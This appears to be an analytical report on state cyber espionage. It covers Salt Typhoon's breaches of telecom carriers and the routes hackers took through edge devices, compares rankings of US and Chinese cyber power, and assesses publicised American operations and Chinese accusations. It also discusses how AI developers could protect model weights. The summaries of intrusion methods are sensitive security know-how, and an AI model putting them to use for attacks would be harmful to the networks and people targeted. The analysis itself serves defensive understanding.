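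The FBI identified none of the people affected, according to *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says* (Klepper, 2024), but press reports named Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were candidates at the time. The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets* described the material from officials' phones as unclassified. The Dutch government's annual cybersecurity assessment, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025*, also mentions private communications of the American president and vice president, but it may be based on the same press reports.

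Most of the carriers' names also come from the press. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream. AT&T and Verizon have in effect confirmed their involvement, because both acknowledged hiring the security company Mandiant to assess the incident. Lumen tracked QTFY and Volt Typhoon, so even a company that is good at tracking Chinese hackers may not keep them out.

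### Counting the victims

In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said the hackers had breached nine American carriers. She said they had spied on the phones of fewer than 100 people, according to Silicon UK's *Ninth Telecoms Firm Hacked By China*.

The FBI gave much larger figures in August 2025, but they count different things. Brett Leatherman, the head of its cyber division, said that the hackers had targeted some 80 countries and that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations. According to Defense One, the FBI had told these organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems, which does not mean they broke in. Citing 600 victims therefore overstates what the FBI reported. Sources disagree about what a third figure, of about 200 American organisations, represents. Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans'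 data* describes them as compromised, while Senator Maria Cantwell (2026) wrote that the hackers had targeted them.

The hackers later broke into organizations outside the telephone industry too. In 2024 they "extensively compromised" the Army National Guard network of one state, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security* (2025). They collected administrators' passwords, network diagrams and the network's traffic with Guard networks in every other state. The department warned in the memo that the hackers could use this material to break into those networks too.

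### Three Chinese companies

On 27 August 2025, intelligence and security agencies from 13 countries published an advisory (AA25-239A) linking the hacking to three Chinese companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) names them as Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The agencies wrote that these companies supply products and services to China's intelligence services, including several units of the PLA and the MSS. They did not set out their evidence for the link. They also avoided the name Salt Typhoon, because the activity they were tracking only partly overlapped with what security companies call by that name.

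China has denied responsibility. The Dutch services said they could corroborate some of the American findings with their own intelligence, though the 13 signatures do not amount to 13 separate investigations. The Record's *Dutch intelligence agencies report country was targeted by Chinese cyber spies* reports that the Dutch victims were small internet and hosting providers. The hackers had access to the providers' routers but, as far as the services knew, went no further into their internal networks.

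That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The Dutch military intelligence service's annual report, MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), repeats the finding about the routers but estimates that defenders probably detect only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. Access to a router is also useful by itself, because customers' traffic passes through it and hackers can use it to reach other targets.

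### How they got in

The hackers concentrated on edge devices, the routers and firewalls that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. According to the 13-country advisory, they usually worked like this:

1. They looked for devices with a known flaw and used it to take control.
2. They changed a device's settings so that it would accept connections from their own addresses, and sometimes added their own login keys.
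3. They copied traffic passing through the device and sent it out through an encrypted or disguised channel that blended in with normal traffic.
4. They used the device's trusted connections to reach other networks.

Telephone companies have many connections to each other's networks, because their customers call each other. Cisco's researchers saw the hackers use one carrier's device to target a device at another carrier, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco Details 'Salt Typhoon' Network Hopping, Credential Theft Tactics*.

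The agencies listed five flaws that the hackers had used in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. A fix for the oldest had been available since 2018, but many carriers never installed it. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. SC Media's *Salt Typhoon exploited 2018 Cisco bug to infiltrate US telecoms* reports that the hackers often signed in with stolen passwords instead of exploiting a flaw, and in one case kept their access for up to three years.

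Carriers had made other basic mistakes. At one carrier, a single administrator account controlled more than 100,000 routers, so the hackers could reach all of them once they took over the account. Neuberger warned that nobody may ever know the full extent of the campaign, because the hackers erased evidence of their activity and the companies kept poor logs. CISA and the FBI published advice for carriers in December 2024 that included keeping logs, listing all the devices on the network and changing default passwords.

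T-Mobile largely avoided a wider breach. Its staff searched for suspicious activity for months and found the hackers early. The company's cybersecurity chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the system the hackers were using. Since T-Mobile could do this, neglect probably explains much of why the intrusions at other carriers lasted so long.

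The government had been slow as well. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. But the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling protocol that the report identified as a weakness. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 only for reconnaissance, if at all. Standards would have helped only if they also required carriers to install fixes and protect administrator accounts.

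### Skill or neglect

The evidence suggests that Salt Typhoon did not need much skill to enter these particular networks, but the hackers may have had more skill than they used. A hacker who can get in through a flaw from 2018 has no reason to risk a zero-day, which may become useless once a defender notices it. The advisory also describes how the hackers got in as "a critical information gap", so the finding that they used no zero-days applies only to the break-ins that investigators could reconstruct.

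Other Chinese hackers use zero-days regularly. Google found that groups linked to China doubled their use of zero-days in 2025, according to The Record's *China's cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. Salt Typhoon showed some skill after getting in, since copying traffic from carriers' routers for years without disturbing the service requires a good knowledge of their equipment.

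CSIS sees signs of much greater skill in how the hackers handled the stolen data. They picked out individuals, including Trump and Vance, from a huge volume of material. CSIS takes this to suggest that they combined their collection with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, but it gives no other evidence for this.

That is thin evidence, because carriers store call records by telephone number, and anyone who had a politician's number could find the calls with an ordinary database search. Wiretap requests, too, identify the line to be tapped. A language model would be more useful for reading large numbers of messages or transcripts, but if the hackers spied on fewer than 100 people's phones, human analysts could have done much of that work. The campaign had also been running since at least 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The hackers may have used language models later,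 but they could have done the targeting described in the published account without them.

### Whether the hackers are gone

In December 2024 officials confirmed that the hackers still had access to American networks and said it was "impossible" to predict when they would be fully removed. Within weeks, AT&T and Verizon declared their networks secure. In 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, Leatherman described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in the networks, so they had still not been fully removed.

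AT&T and Verizon say that Mandiant's assessments support their claims, but outsiders can't check this because the companies have refused to show the assessments to Congress. When Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Mandiant for the documents, the two companies apparently intervened and claimed attorney-client privilege. In February 2026 she asked the committee's chairman to call both chief executives to a hearing. The companies have one good reason for secrecy, since a list of their weaknesses would help the next intruder, but they could let a few cleared officials read the assessments in private.

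Neuberger said that officials would be more confident that the hackers were out once carriers had to meet minimum security standards. According to Ferren, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, the Trump administration has since withdrawn those standards and paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks with China. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI official, called the group an ongoing threat. He said that organisations that contacted the FBI and CISA early had been the most successful at limiting the damage, according to Bittner (2026), in *The CyberWire Daily Podcast 2.23.26*.

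Congressional investigators found another possible weakness in August 2026. China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom still had a large presence in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of the companies' networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This doesn't show that the company helped the hackers or knew about them, because internet traffic routinely crosses networks whose owners have nothing to do with it.

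### How far an AI developer resembles a telephone company

The campaign is a good reason not to take a company's word that nobody has broken in. The ninth carrier discovered it was a victim only after the government published advice on what to look for. Similarly, Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors had a key to its models. AI developers also use routers and firewalls, and have trusted connections to suppliers and cloud companies, so hackers could try to reach them the way they moved between carriers.

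The Salt Typhoon breaches are weaker evidence that the same hackers could steal model weights. A telephone company has to protect a vast number of devices, many of them old, and it can't disconnect them without cutting off customers. It must also exchange traffic with other carriers, including foreign ones. An AI developer can keep its weights on a small number of servers, replace old equipment and block nearly all outgoing traffic. If it sells access to the model, it can't isolate the weights completely, because copies must run on machines that answer customers' requests, but those machines need to send out only the answers.

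Stealing call records also requires copying much less data than stealing an AI model's weights. If a call record takes up 200 bytes and 100 officials each make 20 calls a day, a year of their records would total about 146 megabytes. At one megabyte per second, hackers could copy those records in about two and a half minutes, while a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. A limit on outgoing data that would seriously delay the theft of weights would therefore hardly affect the theft of call records.

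Phone carriers and AI developers also have different incentives to protect their systems. Ferren argues that companies spend too little on security because customers and the public bear most of the harm from a breach. This fits the carriers, since AT&T can keep selling phone service after China has copied its call records. An AI developer whose model weights are stolen could lose much of the value of its most expensive asset, so it has more reason to pay for protection. But it still wouldn't bear all the harm if the theft also damaged national security.

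Salt Typhoon may be a more direct threat to AI developers' know-how than to their weights. Researchers discuss their work by phone and text message, and call records could help a Chinese intelligence service learn who works with whom and choose whom to approach with a bribe or a job offer. There is no public evidence that the hackers used their access this way, and most of the people whose communications they are confirmed to have reached were in government and politics. A developer's security staff can do little about an intruder in a phone company's network, but researchers can protect the content of their conversations by using encrypted apps, as the FBI has advised Americans to do.

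## Rankings of cyber power, from American superiority in 2021 to parity in 2026

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are evidence of what China can do, but not of how it compares with the United States. In 2021 the best-known ranking placed the United States alone in the top tier. In April 2026 a European intelligence service judged that China had probably matched the United States in offensive capability. These two results can't be used to measure how fast China caught up, because they came from different organisations that compared different things.

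### The IISS assessment of 2021

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, began *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* in February 2019 and published it in June 2021. The study covers 15 countries. Four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia), and three are other allies (France, Israel and Japan). Four are countries that the alliance sees as threats (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), and four are at an earlier stage of developing cyber power (India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam).

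Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* lists the seven categories in which the researchers assessed each country:

- the country's strategy for cyberspace
- how the government organises and directs its cyber work
- the ability to gather intelligence by cyber means
- how much the country gains from digital technology and how much it relies on it
- how well it protects its networks and recovers from attacks
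- influence on international cyber policy
- offensive cyber capability

The method was mainly qualitative, so the result depends on the researchers' judgment. They sorted the countries into three tiers and put only the United States in the first. China was in the second, with Russia, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, France and Israel. Few people would consider Canada and China equal in hacking, but the tiers don't show how far apart countries in the same tier are.

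Offence was one of the seven categories the IISS assessed. It judged American offensive capability "probably more developed than that of any other country", but said its full potential remained largely undemonstrated. China ranked below the United States for other reasons too. The IISS considered China's core defences weak and, according to Verdict, also found weaknesses in how China analyses intelligence.

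According to the summary of the finding in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China’s Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021), only the United States had world-leading capabilities in every part of the field. By that standard, China could have hackers as good as America's and still be in the second tier because its defences were weaker.

News reports turned the IISS's finding about China's lag into two different claims. A *Financial Times* headline put China "at least a decade behind", which means that in 2021 it had at best reached the American level of 2011. South China Morning Post's *US remains the world’s dominant power in cyberspace* reported a forecast that the United States would probably stay ahead until at least 2030, which means that China would need at least nine years to close the gap, whatever its size. The IISS gave the two countries' digital economies as the main reason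 for the American lead, so neither claim is an estimate of how long Chinese hackers would need to match American ones.

### Harvard's index

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center instead used a formula to rank countries. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) scored 30 countries on seven objectives that governments pursue by cyber means. These include foreign intelligence, national defence and the destruction of an enemy's infrastructure, but also surveillance of a country's own population and influence over technical standards, which are further from what most people understand by cyber power. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) added an eighth objective, making money through hacking. The United States ranked first and China second in both years.

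For each objective, the researchers multiplied a country's capability by its intent, meaning how strongly its government seems to pursue that objective, and then added up the results. A less capable country can therefore rank higher. For example, a country with a capability of 60 out of 100 and an intent of 0.8 scores 48, while one with a capability of 70 and an intent of 0.5 scores 35.

Capability is itself an average of indicators, each rescaled so that the lowest-scoring country received 0 and the highest received 1. The 2020 index used 27, including patents, high-tech exports, broadband speed and the number of military cyber staff. Most are indirect measures, because researchers can look up a country's patents but not how many zero-days its intelligence agencies hold.

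The index's treatment of known attacks is a bigger problem for comparing China with the United States. In 2020 half of a country's intent score came from operations that others had publicly attributed to it, and a single operation was enough for full marks on an objective. The number of attributed operations also counted towards capability, so a country whose operations went unnoticed scored lower on both measures. China scored 80.3 for intent and the United States 76.7, and Voo and colleagues named attributed attacks as part of the reason. Few American operations against China have become public, so the index probably understates American capability. The researchers suspected a similar effect for secretive countries, including Israel and China.

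The order of the top two also depends on which objectives count. The 2022 ranks were as follows:

| Objective | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 1 | 2 |
| Commercial and technological growth, including industrial espionage | 2 | 1 |
| Destroying or disabling an enemy's infrastructure | 1 | 3 |
| National defence | 3 | 21 |
| Control of information | 1 | 3 |
| Surveillance at home | 4 | 1 |
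| International norms and standards | 1 | 4 |
| Making money through hacking | joint 5 | 2 |

The American ranks average 2.25 and the Chinese ranks about 4.6. If we leave out defence and norms because neither measures the ability to attack, the averages become 2.3 for the United States and 2.0 for China, which puts China first. If we keep only the first three rows, which are closest to theft and sabotage, the United States leads again, by 1.3 to 2.0.

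This calculation is cruder than Harvard's, because it averages ranks and ignores how far apart the scores were. It also treats America's joint fifth place for making money as a decent result, although the United States and 25 other countries scored zero there. Voo and colleagues tested their 2020 ranking by weighting every capability equally, and the order hardly changed. But that test still included all the objectives, and the choice of objectives can put China ahead.

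Changes to the indicators can affect a ranking even more. China ranked first of 30 for defensive capability in 2020 and 29th in 2022, while the United States rose from seventh to first. China's defences can't have worsened that much in two years. The researchers had revised their indicators, and the 2022 edition warns readers not to treat it as a linear step from 2020. Between the two editions, the IISS called China's defences weak.

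The IISS and Harvard disagreed about other countries too. In 2022 Harvard put Vietnam eighth and Israel 19th, while the IISS had put Israel in its second tier and Vietnam in its third. Voo and colleagues accepted that they could not judge from public information how technically complex an attack was. Both rankings put the United States ahead of China, but their differences over other countries suggest that the two teams meant different things by "cyber power".

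### Capability and effects

Beecroft raised a more basic objection just after the IISS published its assessment. He argued that having a capability is different from producing effects with it, and that cyber power should ultimately be judged by whether a country uses its hackers as part of a coherent strategy, gets the result it wanted, and gains more than it loses. For espionage, that means judging the value of the intelligence rather than the quantity of stolen data. A stolen AI training method, for example, helps only a country with the chips and engineers to use it.

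Beecroft also thought that a ranking made at one moment would miss much of what China was doing, because many Chinese operations gather data or access that may become useful only years later. He is probably right, and Volt Typhoon's long stays in American utilities fit that description. But his argument is hard to test, because he expected the effects of Chinese cyber power to emerge over at least the next decade, and until then anyone can attribute a lack of visible results to China's patience.

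### The Dutch judgment of 2026

The official claim of parity comes from one sentence in the Dutch military intelligence service's annual report of 21 April 2026. The service, known as the MIVD, wrote that, all things considered, China is now probably on an equal footing with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

That sentence ends a short paragraph about the PLA, which reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and brought technical capabilities together. The MIVD believes this allowed Chinese hackers to keep changing their tools and infrastructure in 2025, and that China can now combine hacking with military operations more effectively.

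A separate box gives further evidence. Chinese hackers use zero-days and quickly exploit flaws that others have just made public. Chinese companies and research institutions supply them with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. In 2025 the MIVD saw several parts of one PLA unit competing to find flaws in the same type of edge device, which could reflect plentiful talent or poor coordination. The box also includes the estimate that defenders probably detect only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests.

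All of this evidence is about China. The MIVD published nothing about what American hackers can do, how it defines offensive capability, or how close two countries must be to count as equal. Its estimate of how many operations go undetected depends on Dutch defences as well as Chinese skill, and nobody has published a similar estimate for American operations against China. A reorganisation may well explain why China improved, but it doesn't establish that China has reached the American level.

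The service also had an interest in describing a serious threat. In the foreword, its director called for revising the law that governs the Dutch intelligence services.

The judgment still deserves some weight because the MIVD investigates Chinese operations and has secret information that the researchers in London and at Harvard did not have. It may also know a good deal about American capabilities from working with the United States, but it would have to keep that knowledge out of a public report. Readers can't check its reasoning, however, and the MIVD qualified its judgment with "probably".

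A day later, Small Wars Journal's *Assessing US Cyber Power* (2026) rated American cyber intelligence and offensive capabilities world-leading "with high confidence". The two judgments are compatible, because more than one country can be world-leading.

### Four criteria from CSIS

In May 2026 Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at the Washington research organisation CSIS, argued that the United States should regard China as a peer competitor in cyberspace. Her criteria were sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. On offence, she went further than the MIVD, writing that China "even outpaces" the United States. She cited the Dutch judgment of equal footing in support, so her article and the Dutch report are not independent findings of parity.

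Shah's evidence of China's sophistication is mainly a list of victims, including the Treasury, the National Guard, wiretap systems, utilities and military installations overseas. The list shows that Chinese hackers can reach important targets, but not that they needed great skill to do it. Salt Typhoon used a flaw that had a fix available since 2018, and Volt Typhoon got into the Littleton utility through an old firewall flaw. Shah also draws a large conclusion from "suggestions" that China built an AI tool for finding software flaws years before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, without saying who made them. The zero-days that QTFY used against American laboratories would have been stronger evidence. She opens this part of her argument by claiming that China has eclipsed America's other adversaries, which could be true even if China were well behind the United States.

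Shah makes a stronger case on scale, where she does compare the two countries. Private Chinese companies search for flaws and must by law hand over what they find. Shah argues that this makes China faster and more agile than the United States, with its rigid system for buying hacking tools, and that China can rebuild faster than the United States can disrupt it. The history of the relay networks supports the second claim, since a sister network more than doubled in size after one American operation. Her claim about buying tools is plausible, but she gives no figures for how quickly either country starts using a new flaw.

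There is also good evidence that Chinese hackers are stealthy. Volt Typhoon used stolen passwords and hijacked routers to stay hidden in some networks for years, and Shah adds that Chinese hackers increasingly target cloud systems. It is much harder to show that they hide better than Americans do. We know about Chinese methods because defenders eventually discovered them, and if American hackers are better at hiding, there will be less public evidence for the comparison.

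On strategy, Shah contrasts China's clear aims with America's "strategic ambiguity". She cites the 15th Five-Year Plan, in which China set out to become a cyber superpower faster. The plan shows China's ambition but doesn't show that China has achieved it. Shah reads the plan's emphasis on technical resilience as a sign that China needs to improve its own defences.

Shah warns against exaggerating China's strength, but her four criteria (sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy) mostly describe an attacker. None of them measures how well either country protects its networks. The IISS gave defence its own category, and it was one of China's main weaknesses.

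### The American threat assessments

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, business and infrastructure networks. It described Russia as a persistent and advanced threat, and said both countries were developing "premier" attack capabilities. It added that China had shown it could compromise American infrastructure, both for espionage and to gain an advantage in a conflict.

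The agencies do not claim that China equals the United States, but that omission is only weak evidence against parity, because the assessment covers threats to the United States and doesn't rate American capabilities. "Most active" is also not a judgment of skill, since a country can be the most active because it has the most hackers or the most interest in American secrets.

One passage comes closer to what Beecroft asked for because it estimates an effect. The agencies expect that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. That is less damage than a reader might infer from the number of networks China has entered. The passage does not cover electricity or data centres, but it is one of the few official estimates of what China could do with its access.

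According to MeriTalk, the 2025 edition listed public panic as one purpose of Chinese attacks on infrastructure. The 2026 edition leaves this out and doesn't name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, although it warns that China, Russia and others can pre-position themselves in American infrastructure.

Diplomacy may explain the missing names. The administration had reportedly paused sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks, and the assessment describes China as wanting a stable economic relationship. Lack of space may also explain them, because the cyber section is little more than a page long. The agencies still rank China as the most active threat, so the omission is not a sign that they now see its hackers as less of a threat.

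### Whether China caught up

The shift from American superiority to parity is partly due to the IISS and the MIVD comparing different things. The IISS weighed seven categories, and its main reason for putting the United States ahead was economic, while the MIVD compared only offence. China could match the United States in offence in 2026 and still fall short of the first tier under the IISS's method.

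But the IISS also judged offence separately, and in 2021 it thought the United States was probably ahead of every other country. Harvard's 2022 index also ranked the United States first for destructive capability, with Russia second and China third. In 2026 the MIVD thought China was probably level with the United States in offence. The difference in scope therefore can't fully explain the shift from American superiority to parity, although these are cautious judgments by different organisations with different information.

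Some of the remaining difference is probably real growth in Chinese cyber power. China began requiring companies to report software flaws to the government in September 2021, after the IISS published its assessment. The PLA reorganised in 2024, and Google found that groups linked to China doubled their use of zero-days in 2025. The gap may also have narrowed because American cyber power declined. Shah writes that cuts since 2025 have "crippled" the main American cyber agencies.

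Outsiders have also learned more about what China could already do in 2021. Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks by early 2019, about when the IISS began its study, and Salt Typhoon's campaign had started by 2021. Neither became public until 2023 or later, so the IISS could not take them into account. If it had known about them, it might have rated China's offensive capability higher in 2021, and the rise since then would look smaller. It would therefore be a mistake to predict when China will pull ahead by extrapolating from the 2021 ranking and the 2026 judgment.

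## American operations against China and the state of Chinese defences

The claim that China has caught up is hard to test because little is publicly known about American hackers. In May 2026, flying home from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing, President Trump told reporters that "we spy like hell on them too", according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). He said that when Xi brought up American attacks in China, he replied that the United States does "a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". Trump described no particular operation, and he may have been boasting.

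Everything more specific comes from a few cases, and the evidence for them varies. In the table below, "admitted" means an American official has confirmed the operation on the record, "leaked" means internal documents or unnamed officials revealed it, and "alleged" means the claim comes only from the Chinese side.

| Operation | Target | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on China in general | Not specified | Admitted |
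| Stuxnet, exposed in 2010 | Iranian uranium centrifuges | Leaked; officials have hinted at it |
| Shotgiant, from 2009 | Huawei | Leaked |
| Raid on Caracas, January 2026 | Venezuelan power grid and air defences | Cyber Command's support admitted; cyberattack on the grid leaked |
| Accusation of 2022 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Alleged |
| Accusation of 2025 | National Time Service Center | Alleged |

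### Stuxnet and Huawei

Stuxnet was a malicious program that broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has formally claimed responsibility. *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*, by Antiy, a Chinese security company that analysed the program, estimates that Stuxnet damaged 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges and took five years to develop. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to contain everything it needed and spread on USB drives.

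The case is the best evidence that American hackers can sabotage an isolated, well-guarded site, but it is weaker evidence that sabotage can delay a rival for long. Antiy claims that Iran's nuclear programme "was almost permanently stalled", but Iran kept enriching uranium and later installed many more centrifuges.

The closest precedent for stealing from a Chinese AI developer is the NSA's operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported on it in March 2014, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One aim of the operation, code-named Shotgiant, was to find out whether Huawei had links to the PLA, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). Another was to learn how to exploit Huawei's products, because many of the NSA's targets used them. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security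 Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) quotes a document in which the stated purpose is to "gain access to networks of interest" around the world.

The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. It read executives' email, including founder Ren Zhengfei's, and obtained the source code of various products, according to ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports*. It also copied a list of more than 1,400 customers and training documents for engineers. In a document quoted by Lincoln Daily News, the NSA wrote that it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

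Source code, internal email and training documents are much the same as what a spy would want from an AI developer. The evidence is also fairly good, because the NSA wrote the documents for its own use. But the operation is more than a decade old, and the NSA was not trying to help an American company improve its routers. The United States says it does not steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies, so stealing Chinese AI methods for OpenAI or Anthropic would be a change of policy.

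The leaks probably also made the next operation harder. Austin writes in *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences* (2020) that the 2013 disclosures left Chinese leaders feeling almost defenceless. In February 2014 Xi announced that China would become a cyber power and began reforming the institutions responsible.

### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said that the city's lights were largely off because of "a certain expertise" that the United States had. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command was among those "layering different effects" to prepare the way. A spokesperson for the command said it was "proud to support" the operation but did not say what it had done, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled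 blackout* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* recounts that unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars.

Experts disagree about whether hackers caused the blackout, and its length is poor evidence for either view because they interpret it in opposite ways. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that power had returned at several substations within two hours, which he thought too soon if the Americans had bombed them. Experts cited in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* took outages of a couple of hours as a sign of physical attack, because they would expect a purely digital attack to cut power for minutes.

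Photographs and videos of the damage are better evidence. They show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and fires at three or more substations, and the experts who reviewed them thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. Hackers may still have cut the power first, and gunfire and missiles may then have delayed the repairs.

Even if hackers did cut the power in Caracas, the city was an easy target. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* describes a grid that had been failing for years because of poor maintenance and dependence on a single dam. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that the network was "poorly defended, underfunded, under-resourced", but he thought finding the right cyber targets had probably taken months. A Chinese data centre's power supply would presumably be better protected, and in peacetime the hackers would have no aircraft to support them.

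### Two Chinese accusations

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of "tens of thousands" of attacks on Chinese networks, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022). The centre singled out a break-in at Xi'an's Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on aerospace and defence. The university is a plausible target because the US Justice Department describes it as heavily involved in military research.

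The Australia-based researcher Lina Lau reviewed the Chinese reports on the case. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* and inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025) set out the main evidence:

- The investigators found 41 hacking tools. They judged 16 consistent with NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and 23 about 97% similar to leaked tools.
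- The hackers worked on weekdays but not on American holidays such as Independence Day.
- They used American English keyboard settings, and an error in a script revealed a folder name that the investigators linked to the NSA.
- The NSA had supposedly bought four of the internet addresses through two cover companies.

A careful impostor could fake the working hours, the keyboard settings and the folder name. The tools are stronger evidence, but anyone could have used them after the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) reports that some researchers doubted the accusation because it relied on an old, leaked tool. The match would be much more convincing if the tools had been on the university's computers before the leak. In 2023 China announced that it had identified the NSA staff involved,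 but South China Morning Post's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack* reports that state television didn't name them or say how many there were.

American critics say that China never backs up its claims of American hacking. *China's cyber revenge* (2024), by the American security company SentinelOne, argues that Chinese reports mostly recycled leaked American documents until 2023, and that China then stopped offering any technical evidence.

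That criticism is less true of the accusation China made in October 2025. The MSS said that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which generates China's standard time and supplies it to banks, power companies, transport and the armed forces. China's computer emergency response team published a technical account, reprinted in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. It describes the operation as follows:

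1. From March 2022 the hackers used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on more than ten employees.
2. They took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they used that computer remotely more than 80 times.
3. They planted hacking tools on a network-management computer and installed improved versions in spring 2024. The investigators counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files in all.
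4. In May and June 2024 they attacked a login server and a firewall from inside the network. They also tried to reach a high-precision timing system.

The MSS said the hackers wanted to be able to disable the timing system, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. If that is true, the United States was pre-positioning itself in China much as Volt Typhoon did in American utilities.

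The investigators blamed the NSA mainly because one tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that the Shadow Brokers had leaked, but someone else could have adapted the leaked version. The phone hacking, the first step in the alleged operation, has some outside support because the Chinese account identifies it with Operation Triangulation, a real attack on iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023. But Kaspersky did not attribute that attack to the NSA, and The Record found no allied government or private company that supported China's accusation.

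The NSA told The Record that it "does not confirm nor deny" allegations about its operations. The American embassy did not address the accusation but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat, according to Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). Neither denied the accusation, but the NSA would presumably give the same answer if it were false.

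China also had a motive to accuse the United States, since less than two months earlier 13 countries had blamed three Chinese companies for hacking. The accusation could still be true, because a centre that supplies time signals to the Chinese armed forces is an obvious target for the NSA, and Trump has said that American hackers are active in China.

### Why American operations are seldom public

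Most detailed public reports about hacking come from security companies, which learn about break-ins largely from their customers' networks. The best-known companies are Western and sell mainly to Western businesses and governments, which Chinese hackers attack. A Chinese research institute is unlikely to be a customer, so these companies are less likely to notice American hackers on its network.

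Western security companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they do notice. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) found that Western companies' reports about Western hackers became fewer and less detailed between 2010 and 2022. They concluded that geopolitics increasingly influenced what the companies published. CyberScoop has described security companies and American agencies informally sharing information, in an industry that employs many former spies. Some companies protect a client from state hackers without publishing anything about it.

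According to *A tale of two cybers*, security companies mostly write about sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, because those groups can't afford their services. So the public evidence is incomplete even on Chinese hacking.

Chinese companies could fill the gap in public reporting on American operations, but for years they published little. SentinelOne says that this was policy, and that they had probably been writing such reports and holding them back since at least 2016. Antiy's reply to SentinelOne suggests that limited ability was also a reason. In it, Antiy admits to a "huge gap" in capacity and resources, and compares its analysts to a rabbit watching for an eagle in the fog. Antiy has an interest in making the NSA look fearsome, but as a security company it gains little from admitting that it is outmatched.

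Western companies may soon see even less of what happens in Chinese networks. In January 2026 The Edge Singapore reported that China had told companies to replace security products from American and Israeli suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, by mid-year. Chinese officials feared the software could send sensitive data abroad, according to Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*.

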